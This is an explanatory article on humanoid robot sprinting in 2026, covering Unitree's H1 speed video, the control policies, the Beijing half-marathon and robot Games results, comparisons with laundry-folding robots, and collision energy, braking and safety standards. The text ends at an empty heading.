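Part of the Noetix robot's success came from how its policy handled past sensor readings. Above about 4 m/s, the jolts from landing dominate the sensor data. In simulation, a basic network that received the last ten readings as one long list reached only about 6.0 m/s. Four other networks, designed to use the order of the readings or to estimate the robot's state, reached 6.5 m/s.

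Turning needed a different reward. The usual one compares the torso's turning rate with the commanded rate, but a running robot's torso twists back and forth with every step. In the simulated test, the tightest circle that a policy trained to suppress this twisting could run at 6.5 m/s had a radius of 147 metres. Huang and colleagues then based the reward on the direction the whole body was travelling, which changes much more slowly. The radius fell to 24 metres, tight enough for the bend of a standard running track, and the robot began to lean into the turn without being rewarded for it.

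When Crowley and colleagues searched in simulation for Cassie's fastest gait, long, infrequent steps worked better than the quick ones they had expected. Quick steps left the feet too little time on the ground, which required larger forces. Above about 3 m/s, the motors that move Cassie's legs sideways at the hip had already reached their maximum torque.

The main problem for the G1 was heat. In early tests, its motors shut down after about 50 metres and the robot fell. Inami and colleagues added a penalty for hip torque to the reward, fitted metal plates to carry heat away, and wrote a program that lowers the target speed when the motor electronics reach 120 °C. In the 100 metres at the August 2026 Games in Beijing, this program activated after 22.1 seconds, shortly before the finish.

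In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) ran a G1 at up to 3.3 m/s and covered hundreds of metres outdoors. Their robot was slower, but they also connected its running policy to cameras and planning software that steered it around obstacles. The sprint policies can't avoid obstacles by themselves.

### What is known about Unitree's controller

Unitree has not publicly described the controller used in the April video. It states in its prospectus that its motion control uses reinforcement learning algorithms, and that research on whole-body control in general now centres on this method. It names Zhang Yangguang, its head of algorithms and software, as leader of its high-speed running work. The prospectus also describes training in simulation, measurements of the real robot and random variation, but in a passage about handling objects rather than running.

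Unitree has also released training code, and Inami and colleagues built their G1 policy on it. The modified H1 therefore most likely ran with the kind of policy described here. But the published code doesn't show what reward, motor model or target speeds Unitree used for the sprint. Lin and colleagues complain that the models behind humanoid running demonstrations are often unavailable.

### How autonomous was the April run?

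heise online gives no source for its statement that the modified H1 ran "completely autonomously". Whether the statement is right depends on which task it refers to, since a robot can balance by itself while a person steers it.

The modified H1 must have balanced by itself, because a person with a remote control could not have reacted quickly enough to correct its steps. In Usain Bolt's reaction time of 0.146 seconds, a robot running at 10 m/s travels almost 1.5 metres, and a foot lands and leaves the ground.

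How the modified H1 steered is much less certain. Inami and colleagues' G1 followed a lane by sight. Its head camera took 15 images a second, and a program trained on 3,300 pictures of running tracks found the lane lines in the camera's images. Another program corrected for the head rolling from side to side by 2 to 3 degrees. A separate computer then calculated the path and sent a speed and turning rate to the running policy. The modified H1 had no head, so it would have needed a camera or lidar elsewhere on its body to do the same. At 10 m/s, it would have travelled 67 centimetres between images if its camera ran at the G1's rate.

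More simply, a person could have corrected the robot's direction by remote control, as an operator did during Cassie's 100-metre runs. Remote control was common among Chinese racing robots at the time. The Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) mentions both remote-controlled and autonomous robots in the half-marathon test that weekend, and only 38 per cent of the entries in the race itself navigated autonomously.

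The robot could also have run blind, using a gyroscope to hold its direction. A 1-degree error would then carry it 1.7 metres sideways over 100 metres, more than the width of a lane. The drift in the video fits this explanation well, but a clumsy operator or a poor lane-following program could also have caused it.

Even if the robot did steer itself, following a straight track is a narrow kind of autonomy. Fern calls it "specialized autonomy" and compares it to early self-driving cars that could only keep to their lane. He would be more interested to see a robot cross a crowded market it had never been to.

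A person usually gives the robot its start command. The rules of the August 2026 Games banned outside control only after the start, so an operator started Inami and colleagues' robot just after the official signal. If someone at Unitree did the same in April, the run could still count as autonomous under those rules.

Stopping can be harder than starting. Cassie's running policy could only step on the spot when told to stop, so Crowley and colleagues trained a second policy to stand still. When they switched from running to standing at an arbitrary moment, Cassie fell more than nine times out of ten. Waiting to switch until one foot was at its highest point raised the success rate to about two in three. When they also commanded a slight backward speed to cancel the running policy's tendency to creep forward, Cassie stopped safely in every one of more than 20 trials.

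## How fast did humanoid robots run in later races?

On 17 March 2026, a few weeks before the video of the modified H1, Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing told an audience that humanoid robots had not yet reached the top human level over 100 metres. He predicted that they would be "a bit faster than Usain Bolt" by the middle of the year, according to China Daily.

Humanoid robots outran Usain Bolt about seven weeks later than forecast. On 17 August Unitree published a peak speed slightly above Bolt's, and on 22 August a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, against his 9.58. By 26 August the best time had fallen to 8.64 seconds, which was more than the "a bit faster" of the forecast. The robots that beat Bolt's time came from two of Unitree's rivals, X-Humanoid and Honor, while Unitree's own team took 12.41 seconds.

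### The Beijing half-marathon

The first big race after the April video was Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots on 19 April. Honor's Lightning won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, an average of 7.0 m/s over 21.1 kilometres. The human world record, set by Jacob Kiplimo in Lisbon in March, was 57 minutes 20 seconds, or 6.1 m/s. Lightning was also faster than Kiplimo's 56 minutes 42 seconds in Barcelona, which World Athletics had refused to recognise.

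Only six of the 21 humanoids that started the 2025 race finished it (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, more than three times as long as Lightning took a year later. The field grew from about two dozen teams in 2025 to more than 100 in 2026 (*Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026).

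Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) cites a report that another Honor robot finished ahead of Lightning, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but a person steered it by remote control. Lightning navigated autonomously, and the scoring rules gave extra weight to autonomy. The two robots' times differed by only 4.4 per cent, so a small bonus would have reversed their order. According to the race's hosts, about 40 per cent of the robots navigated autonomously, and operators steered the rest.

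Unitree entered the H1 for the first time. Wang said the team had worked on the robot's endurance and feet to prepare it for slopes and bends. Honor's robots took the top three places, with the runners-up finishing in about 51 and 53 minutes. News reports about the leaders give no time for the H1, so it is unclear whether it finished or how far behind it was.

### Unitree's "Superman"

Unitree's next running figure, also a peak speed from a company video, was 12.66 m/s. The video, released on 17 August, showed a new humanoid nicknamed "Superman", which has 0.85-metre legs and could jump 2 metres from a standing start. Unitree said it had spent a little over three months developing the robot and still had many improvements to make, according to Yicai Global. Work on it therefore began around the first half of May, roughly a month after the modified H1's video.

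Superman's peak speed is 2 to 3 per cent above Usain Bolt's, so in this narrow sense Unitree itself fulfilled its founder's forecast. As with the April run, the company gave no 100-metre time. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) points out that Unitree also gave no details of the running surface or of how often the robot could repeat the speed.

The sprint equation used earlier for people gives a rough idea of the missing time. At a steady 12.66 m/s, 100 metres takes 7.9 seconds, and the start adds roughly τ, the time the runner needs to reach 63 per cent of top speed. Superman would beat 9.58 seconds only if its τ were below about 1.7 seconds. Most people have a τ below that, at around 1.2 seconds, but the sprinting robots at the Games that opened five days later probably did not.

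### The 100 metres at the 2026 Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran from 22 to 26 August in the same Beijing speed-skating hall as the first. According to Xinhua, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots for 51 events. The organisers split the 100 metres into groups for large and small robots, and all the fastest times came from the large group.

The robots in the sprints ran without anyone steering them. Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) reports that operators could give their robots only the start command in every event except two obstacle races. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) reports that just over 40 per cent of events required autonomy, but Yicai Global was probably describing only the track events, since the Games also included household and factory tasks.

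The 2026 times are also easier to interpret than those of 2025, when the winner's official 21.50 seconds reflected a large deduction for autonomy. Such a deduction has no purpose when every sprinter is autonomous, so the 2026 times are presumably the actual running times. Most coverage compares the 2026 winner's 8.64 seconds with 21.50 and finds that the winning speed rose by a factor of 2.5. Compared with the 2025 winner's actual time of 26.87 seconds, the factor is 3.1.

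The first fast time came in the ninth heat, held during the opening ceremony. Cao (2026), who watched from the hall, reports in *机器人运动会百米跑进9秒39，打破博尔特纪录* that Honor's Lightning led until Tiangong Ultra overtook it just before the finish. Tiangong Ultra finished in 9.39 seconds and Lightning in 9.47, a gap of about a metre at their speed. Unitree's robot came third and fell after crossing the line.

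Two hours later that evening, another robot beat the 9.39-second time by running 9.32 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Global Times' preview of the 100-metre final (2026) attributes heat times of 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds to Tiangong robots from different teams.

Lightning had also run 9.32 seconds, but in a practice run before the Games opened. Honor put its peak speed in that run at 14.5 m/s, according to *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026). *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that the company had lengthened the robot's legs from 95 to 105 centimetres since the half-marathon.

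In practice runs, Lightning reached a top speed of 14.5 m/s and covered 100 m in 9.32 seconds. Those figures imply an acceleration time constant, τ, of about 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 for Usain Bolt. Lightning therefore accelerated much more slowly than Bolt but made up for it with a top speed about 2 m/s higher. Tiangong Ultra seems to have relied even more on top speed. Guo Yijie, an engineer at X-Humanoid, told Global Times after the heats that it accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed.

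On 25 August, Tiangong Ultra finished in 8.86 seconds in the second round, and Lightning finished in 8.94 in the repechage, a second chance for runners that had missed direct qualification. All five robots in the next day's final finished in under 9.58 seconds, according to Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026). Tiangong Ultra won in 8.64. A team using Lightning came third, according to photo captions in Xinhuanet's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026).

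The winner's average speed was 11.6 m/s, 15 per cent higher than the modified H1's peak in April. The winner's peak speed is unpublished, but it would have been about 13.4 m/s with a human τ of 1.2 seconds, or about 16 m/s with Lightning's τ of 2.5 seconds. Guo's description of a slow start and a fast finish suggests a peak towards the upper end of that range.

X-Humanoid had changed almost all of Tiangong Ultra since 2025. Its engineers told Yicai Global that the robot had stronger joint motors, better cooling, a lighter build and a shape with less air resistance. It also navigated differently. In 2025 most robots followed the painted lines on the track, but Tiangong Ultra now located itself on a map of the course and could sprint without relying on the lines.

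### Tianzhuo is a team, Tiangong Ultra a robot

Some reports credit the 9.39 seconds to "Tianzhuo" and others to "Tiangong Ultra". Both are correct, because Tiangong Ultra is X-Humanoid's robot model and Tianzhuo is one of several teams that raced with it. Xinhua reported that the results notice in the hall named the team, while many English-language reports name the model. Live Science gives both, crediting the 1,500 metres to "Team Tianzhuo's Tiangong Ultra". A Beijing Municipal Government photo caption refers to "the Tianzhuo robot", which could be misread as the name of a model.

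The 100-metre champion ran for a different team, Tianjiao. *视频|百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (Zhang, 2026) describes Tianjiao as a joint team of Peking University and X-Humanoid. A third team, Tiangong, won the 400 metres.

Tiangong Ultra holds all the main records from the Games, but more than one machine of that model set them. A team representative told Xinhua that the robots had the same basic body, but that the teams adapted the control software and cooling to each event, which affects comparisons across distances. Live Science calls the 400-metre winner "the same robot" as the 100-metre champion, but the two were only the same model.

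### Unitree's 12.41 seconds

Unitree's team finished last of three in the 100-metre heat in which another team ran 9.39 seconds. iFeng's *机器人100米预赛小组垫底，宇树科技回应* (2026) confirms Unitree's time of 12.41 seconds, an average of 8.1 m/s. The result was trending in China by the next morning, six days after the Superman video.

The company responded the same night, saying that it had concentrated on its mass-produced robots and not prepared properly for the Games. It said it had to withdraw from several events because it was short of time, new robots and opportunities for testing. Unitree had won four gold medals in running events in 2025. As of 24 August, it had won no track medals at the 2026 Games, according to Yicai Global.

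Neither iFeng nor Cao names the model that ran. A rehearsal clip that spread online two days before the Games shows a sprinting robot veering off the track, hitting equipment and buckling at the waist. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies it as an H1. Someone had therefore probably brought an H1 to the hall, but Unitree's team may have used a different model in the heat.

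The finishing time is a better clue to which robot ran. A robot with the modified H1's top speed of 10.1 m/s would finish in 12.41 seconds with a τ of about 2.5 seconds, the same as Lightning's in practice. With Superman's top speed of 12.66 m/s, τ would have to be almost 5 seconds, an extremely slow start. Superman may have run well below its limit or stumbled, but Unitree had complained of too few new robots, and a machine much like the modified H1 could have run this time without any mishap. If such a machine ran, the April robot's 100-metre time, which Unitree never published, was probably around 12 to 12.5 seconds.

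### 400 and 1,500 metres

Tiangong Ultra won the 400 metres on 23 August in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record of 43.03. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) lists the other three finalists, all Lightning robots, at 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds. The winner averaged 10.5 m/s and the runner-up 10.1 m/s over the full lap, including the start, so both averages at least matched the modified H1's peak speed.

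They also did it around bends, which the modified H1 did not do in its video. If the bends had the 36.5-metre radius of a standard track, a robot running at 10.5 m/s had to lean inwards by about 17 degrees. In *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, Scott Walter, research director at the robotics investment fund RoboStrategy, says the winning robots could not "run the curve to slow down". That can only be true of the robots built for the 100 metres, and it shows how narrowly the teams had specialised them.

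Tianzhuo's robot won the 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record of 3 minutes 26 seconds. The next two robots finished in 2:30.00 and 2:30.22, both averaging about 10 m/s.

The 1,500-metre winner averaged 10.6 m/s, slightly faster than the 400-metre winner. The average speed of the human world record is 22 per cent lower over 1,500 metres than over 400 metres, because muscles tire. A robot's motors don't tire in that way, and its slow start has less effect on its average speed in a longer race.

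Heat limits the robots and affects how they run. X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Tiangong Omni, won the small group's 400 metres in 45.66 seconds with its hands held up near its face. Its engineers had planned a human arm swing, but its motion drifted from this during reinforcement learning. Han Gang, a motion control expert at the company, explains in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that swinging the arms fast can overheat the shoulder joints and use so much energy that the robot can't complete the lap at speed. In a half-marathon, he adds, the hip joints are the main concern.

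### Results after April 2026

The table lists the main results after the modified H1's run. Speeds in brackets are averages over the whole distance. As of the beginning of December 2026, the 8.64-second run in the final was still the fastest reported 100 metres by a humanoid.

| Date | Robot | Distance or peak | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Lightning (Honor) | half-marathon | 50 min 26 s (7.0 m/s) | road race, autonomous |
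| 19 April | another Honor robot | half-marathon | 48 min 19 s (7.3 m/s) | same race, remote-controlled |
| 17 August | Superman (Unitree) | peak speed | 12.66 m/s | company video |
| before 22 August | Lightning | 100 m | 9.32 s (10.7 m/s), peak 14.5 m/s | practice run |
| 22 August | Tiangong Ultra, Tianzhuo team | 100 m | 9.39 s (10.6 m/s) | heat at the Games |
| 22 August | Unitree's team, model unnamed | 100 m | 12.41 s (8.1 m/s) | same heat |
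| 22 August | Tiangong robot, another team | 100 m | 9.32 s (10.7 m/s) | later heat |
| 23 August | Tiangong Ultra, Tiangong team | 400 m | 38.15 s (10.5 m/s) | final |
| 23 August | Tiangong Ultra, Tianzhuo team | 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s (10.6 m/s) | final |
| 25 August | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m | 8.86 s (11.3 m/s) | second round |
| 25 August | Lightning | 100 m | 8.94 s (11.2 m/s) | repechage |
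| 26 August | Tiangong Ultra, Tianjiao team | 100 m | 8.64 s (11.6 m/s) | final |

### What a timed race adds to a peak-speed video

The April video is consistent with the modified H1 taking either 11 or 13 seconds to run 100 metres. A timed race would have shown which figure was closer.

A company also can't choose when a race takes place. For a video, engineers can film a robot fifty times and publish the best run without saying how many failed, so a video probably overstates what the robot does on an average day. In a heat, the robot gets one attempt, on a track it shares with rivals. Unitree said it had lacked time, new robots and testing before the Games, and a company can wait until it has all three before it films. Unitree's 12.41 seconds may therefore understate what its robots could do on a good day.

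Racing robots against each other also makes their speeds easier to compare. When Lightning and Tiangong Ultra run side by side, spectators can see which is ahead, and an error in the clock affects both times about equally. The 400-metre final showed directly that Tiangong Ultra was faster than three Lightnings that day. Comparing MirrorMe's Bolt on a treadmill with the modified H1 on a track, however, relies on measurements from two companies using separate instruments.

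Comparing the robots with Usain Bolt depends on how the races were timed. humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* notes that reports of the heat describe neither the timing method nor the start procedure. The worst plausible case is timing by hand. A person with a stopwatch usually reacts late to the start signal and so records a 100-metre time about a quarter of a second too short. Correcting for that would make the 9.39 seconds slightly slower than Bolt's 9.58, but the 8.64 seconds in the final would become about 8.9, still well ahead of Bolt's time.

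However, a race time doesn't show the peak speed, which engineers need to know how fast a leg can move or how hard a foot lands. The robot that ran 8.64 seconds could have peaked anywhere from about 13 to 16 m/s. The most useful record would be a race with speed measured every few metres, as a laser did for Usain Bolt in Berlin. Lightning's practice run comes closest, with a total time and a peak speed, but both figures come from Honor.

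The Beijing times also did not include stopping. The organisers had put a padded barrier behind the finish, and the robots ran into it instead of braking. After the 9.39-second heat, Tiangong Ultra lost its balance and hit the barrier hard, while Lightning collapsed and was taken away on a stretcher. In the final, several robots, including the champion, crashed into the padding. The Associated Press reports that staff sprayed the robots lying on the ground with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away.

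Human sprinters also cross the line at full speed, so the barrier gave the robots no unfair advantage over the 100 metres. But it did let their builders avoid designing for braking, which would have added weight and taken training time. Guinness requires a robot to finish standing, so the fastest run in Beijing would not count, and Cassie's 24.73 seconds would remain the record.

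## What does sprinting show about usefulness and safety?

Experts disagree about whether running at 10 metres per second brings humanoid robots closer to useful work. Some of their comments are about the modified H1's sprint, but the best-known ones are about the Beijing half-marathon eight days later. The sprint tested motors and balance for a few seconds on a straight track, while the half-marathon tested endurance and, for the autonomous robots, navigation along a known course.

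### The case for speed

After the April sprint, Zhou Di told Hu that extreme tests like this improve a robot's balance, its handling of difficult terrain and its immediate reactions. Robots need all of these outside the laboratory.

The argument that sprinting makes robots more useful is strongest for balance. Running near a robot's limit exposes errors in a simulation that slow walking hides, such as a short delay or an overestimate of motor torque. Correcting them improves the simulation for every other movement too. Ordinary work also needs control about as fast as sprinting does. China's first national standards for humanoids allow a robot at most 20 milliseconds to recalculate its whole-body motion, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That is 50 times a second, the same command rate as in the Noetix robot's sprint.

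The sprint is much weaker evidence about terrain and reactions, because the track was flat and nothing got in the robot's way.

Yiru Zhou reports a more general claim by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, that advanced mobility is a prerequisite for complex tasks. A robot that fetches laundry from upstairs does need to climb stairs, but most jobs require far less speed than the modified H1 has. The Chinese standards set a minimum walking speed of 1 m/s on flat ground without a load, and the standard H1 was already three times as fast in 2024. Some jobs don't need legs. Memo, a household robot from the start-up Sunday, moves on wheels and is one of the best laundry folders of 2026.

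Jonathan Hurst told Scientific American that dismissing the racing robots is like looking at the first cars and complaining that they don't fly. He was talking about the half-marathon, which he sees as a turning point for global interest in robotics. His case for the races is more about money and people than technology. He thinks the field is now big enough for the hard work to begin.

Hurst co-founded Agility Robotics, so he has a stake in that interest. By April, the company had spent much of the previous two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to operate safely in a warehouse, which also suggests that little of the remaining difficulty lies in speed.

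X-Humanoid, which makes the fastest robot, has similar priorities. Its head of standards, E Lei, told Beijing Daily in November that the next goal is steady work rather than pushing limits. One job the centre has in mind is calibrating infrared thermometers and electronic scales, which is repetitive, high-volume work. Yu Chao, chief executive of Lumos Robotics, told Reuters during the August Games that such events can improve hardware and showcase the industry, but that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency."

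### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the half-marathon "a stupid publicity stunt." He has argued for nearly a decade that people confuse performance with competence. A person who can run a half-marathon can almost certainly also cross a busy street and find the way home, so it is reasonable to infer those abilities from the running. But engineers have to develop each ability in a robot, and a fast time is no evidence that they have developed the others.

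Brooks's argument fits the April sprint even better, though he was not talking about it. The modified H1 had no hands, may not have been able to see, and drifted off its line on a straight track. Lightning at least followed a course for 21 kilometres, although it hit a barricade, fell and stayed down until its handlers stood it up.

A robot that carries boxes all day has to get rid of heat, as a long-distance runner does. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists heat management and durability among the main demands of continuous factory work. Brooks therefore goes too far when he says of the half-marathon that "there is nothing useful that you could use in any application." His objection is much stronger on safety and on dealing with people, which neither run tested.

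Alan Fern was also talking about the half-marathon when he said it showed engineering and investment but no scientific advance. He pointed out that many robots broke in the 2025 race, while the 2026 machines held together. Factory buyers care more about that durability than about whether the training algorithm is new. The sprint is poor evidence of durability because it probably lasted less than 15 seconds.

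Zheng Lei, chief economist at the financial technology company Samoyed Cloud, called the April sprint an important first step, but told Hu that practical use depends on staying balanced at high speed, avoiding obstacles in real time and coordinating several tasks. Olkin and colleagues' G1 could already steer around obstacles at a third of the modified H1's speed, which is faster than most indoor work requires.

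Zheng's other objection, that robots still lack precise hand skills, is harder to answer because running faster does not improve those skills. Zheng gives picking up glass shards as an example of a job that is difficult for robots.

### Why folding a shirt can be harder than running

The roboticist Yanran Ding said after the half-marathon that people wrongly assume running one at record speed is harder for a robot than folding laundry. They judge each task by how hard it is for humans.

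A robot that takes 2-metre steps covers 100 metres in 50 nearly identical steps, on a track that stays the same throughout. In training, its policy can practise that step millions of times, and after every command it can earn a reward for running at the right speed.

A shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it. The Noetix robot's policy tracks 17 joint angles, but a shirt has no joints. Even a crude model of the fabric as a grid of 20 by 20 points needs three coordinates per point, or 1,200 numbers. Cameras can't see the points on hidden layers. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University adds in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a shirt may be inside out or have a sleeve trapped under another garment.

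The reward is a problem too, because it is clear only at the end whether a fold has succeeded. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DSWAM*, describe a two-armed robot that takes an average of 1 minute 44 seconds to fold an item. At 50 commands a second, that is 5,200 commands. If each command reduced the value of a later reward by 1 per cent, as in the running example, a reward for the finished fold would be worth almost nothing at the first grasp:

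0.99⁵²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

Engineers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but they have to define what a half-folded shirt should look like. Many instead let the robot learn from recorded examples. *DeMaVLA* (2026), an earlier system that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, used 37 hours of folding data from real robots, including 21.9 hours with shirts.

Some fabric tasks are much easier than others. *FabricBench* (2026) tested six policies in simulation, with 50 trials of each task. The best policy lifted a piece of silk in 98 per cent of trials. The two best at folding a T-shirt succeeded in only 36 per cent, and two others never did.

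Folding is even harder for a humanoid. Fung points out that a fixed robot arm can reach across a table without falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips, legs and feet to stay upright. Good balance helps here, which gives Zhou Di's argument some support, but balancing while standing and reaching is a different skill from sprinting.

### Household and factory work in 2026

By late 2026 some robots folded laundry very reliably. Ding's comparison, made in April, needs an update for that reason.

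| Robot | Build | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo (Sunday) | two arms on a wheeled base | folding laundry in unfamiliar places | 99.1% |
| Robot tested by Zhu and colleagues | two arms | folding shirts, skirts, trousers and towels | 96.3% |
| Figure's humanoids | two legs and two arms | whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

Zhu and colleagues improved on the earlier system's 92.5 per cent success rate. They followed the same test protocol, which *DeMaVLA* describes as 20 trials for each of the four types of item. If they also ran 80 trials in total, the new system failed three times and the old one six times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each type of item came in only two versions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system handles unfamiliar clothes.

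Memo's result is stronger on that point. Sunday tested its ACT-2 model in surroundings not included in its training. According to humanoid.guide, the clothes included inside-out trousers, 8XL shirts and baby clothes, and testers knocked some of them to the floor mid-fold. At a 99.1 per cent success rate, the robot fails about once in 111 attempts. If each garment counts as one attempt, a household that washes 30 garments at a time would see a failure roughly every four loads.

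Figure, a Californian company, tested its humanoids on broader tasks, including tidying living rooms and making beds, and counted a trial as successful only if the robot completed the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate of 56 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The improvement is large, but a robot that succeeds 56 per cent of the time would complete three such tasks in a row only about 18 per cent of the time.

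Folding alone is therefore no longer a good example of something robots can't do, but the full laundry chore still is. Fung wrote in October that no robot could reliably carry the basket, sort the clothes, load and empty the machine, hang everything up, and then fold and iron it. The best folding results also come from robots without legs, though Figure's lower score may be due as much to the wider range of tasks as to the humanoid body.

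Factories are more orderly than homes, but failures are less acceptable there. The new Chinese standards require a robot to grasp rigid objects with one arm in at least 90 per cent of attempts, and soft or fragile ones in at least 85 per cent. E Lei calls such figures a minimum. A robot that tried to pick up a part every 10 seconds and succeeded 90 per cent of the time would miss 36 parts an hour. It could still be useful if it detected each miss and tried again. Fung therefore proposes judging robots by whether they recover from mistakes and how long they can work before a person has to step in, neither of which a 100-metre sprint measures.

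### The energy of a collision

A robot's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. For the modified H1 at 10 m/s, this gives

½ × 62 × 10² = 3,100 joules

A cyclist riding at 31 kilometres per hour has the same kinetic energy as the robot if the rider and bicycle together weigh 85 kilograms. A human sprinter of the robot's weight and speed also has the same energy, but a sprinter has a softer body and can usually see whoever is in the way.

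If the robot hit a stationary 70-kilogram person and the two moved on together, they would travel at 4.7 m/s after absorbing about 1,600 joules in the impact. If they compressed by 10 centimetres in total, the average force would be about 16,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a family car.

The Chinese standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. At that speed, a robot that weighs as much as the modified H1 has about 8 joules of kinetic energy, one four-hundredth of what the H1 had in its sprint. A robot that works beside people will therefore spend much of its time at a twentieth of the record speed.

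### Stopping without falling

At a steady braking rate a, a robot moving at speed v stops within a distance of

d = v² ÷ (2a)

A robot running at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. The ground has to push backwards on it with a force of about half its weight, so its feet slip unless the coefficient of friction is at least 0.51. To avoid pitching forward, the robot also has to plant its feet far enough ahead of its body that the line between them is about 27 degrees from vertical.

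The robot also has to notice the obstacle first. The table includes 0.2 seconds for this, enough time for a camera like the one on Inami and colleagues' G1 to take three images.

| Speed | Kinetic energy at 62 kg | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Total with a 0.2-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s (advised limit near people) | 8 J | 0.03 m | 0.13 m |
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 31 J | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
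| 3.3 m/s (standard H1) | 340 J | 1.1 m | 1.7 m |
| 10 m/s (modified H1) | 3,100 J | 10 m | 12 m |

A sprinting H1 would therefore need about 12 metres of clear space ahead of it, which is more than most rooms have. The sprinters at the August Games relied on a padded barrier to stop them instead of braking.

An emergency stop is also more complicated for a humanoid than for a robot arm bolted to the floor. The arm can cut its power and lock its joints, but a humanoid that cuts its power falls over. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, a 62-kilogram robot releases about 550 joules as it falls, even from a standstill. That is more than its kinetic energy when running at 4 m/s, so a low speed limit doesn't remove the danger. At 10 m/s, cutting the power would not shorten the stopping distance, because with a coefficient of friction of 0.5 the fallen robot would slide about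 10 metres.

Accidents also happened away from the running track at the August Games. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that a humanoid in the weightlifting event crashed into the judges' table.

Brakes and speed limits are a robot's last safeguard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares AI training data. Cass argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decision-making. He wants makers to show how their robots learn from every failure, and estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in systems for collecting that data. iMerit would profit from this work, but the comparison is reasonable because a home with children and pets is at least as unpredictable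 as a road.

### Where the safety standards stand

In 2026 the international safety standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a draft. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need continuous control to stay upright and may become unstable without power. The definition applies regardless of how many legs a robot has, and it includes robots that balance on wheels.

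Older standards don't fully cover balancing robots that move around industrial workplaces. According to ISO's proposal for the new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces.

Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 and was planned to take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta makes robot components and belongs to the group writing the draft. By June 2026, ISO had sent the draft to the responsible committee for consultation. A wider vote and final approval must still follow, so publication is likely around the middle of 2028. European standards bodies are preparing the same text as a European standard. DIN, the German standards institute,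 dates the start of that project to January 2026.

Humanoids may leave their safety cages before then. Koetsier wrote in October 2026 that they would do so within 18 months, or by about April 2028.

Even after publication, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also won't cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. The standard could apply to an H1 that steers itself around a factory, but not to any H1 on a public running track. A planned second part will deal with how companies integrate such robots into particular jobs.

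The relevant standard for homes and public places is ISO 13482. According to ISO, its second edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition sets requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people, and will replace the 2014 edition.

China has moved faster on standards for what humanoids can do. Its market regulator announced the first six national standards in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, planning, movement, object handling and simulation tests. Beijing Daily calls the limit of 0.5 m/s near people a safety red line, but Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes all six standards as "recommended", so makers can choose not to follow them.

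Binding safety rules are at a much earlier stage. Xinhua reported that on 2 December China's industry ministry announced a week of public consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry is asking whether to start writing these standards and has not yet proposed any limits on speed or impact force for them.

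## Why does Unitree publish speed records?

Unitree has not said why it filmed the modified H1's sprint. It released the video 22 days after the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted its application to sell shares. That timing fits a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, because Unitree was claiming speed records years before it applied. In its prospectus, Unitree lists a run of 3.3 m/s by its A1 robot dog in 2020 and one of 4.7 m/s by the Go1 in 2021, which it calls a world record for robot dogs of similar size.

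### The videos and the share offering

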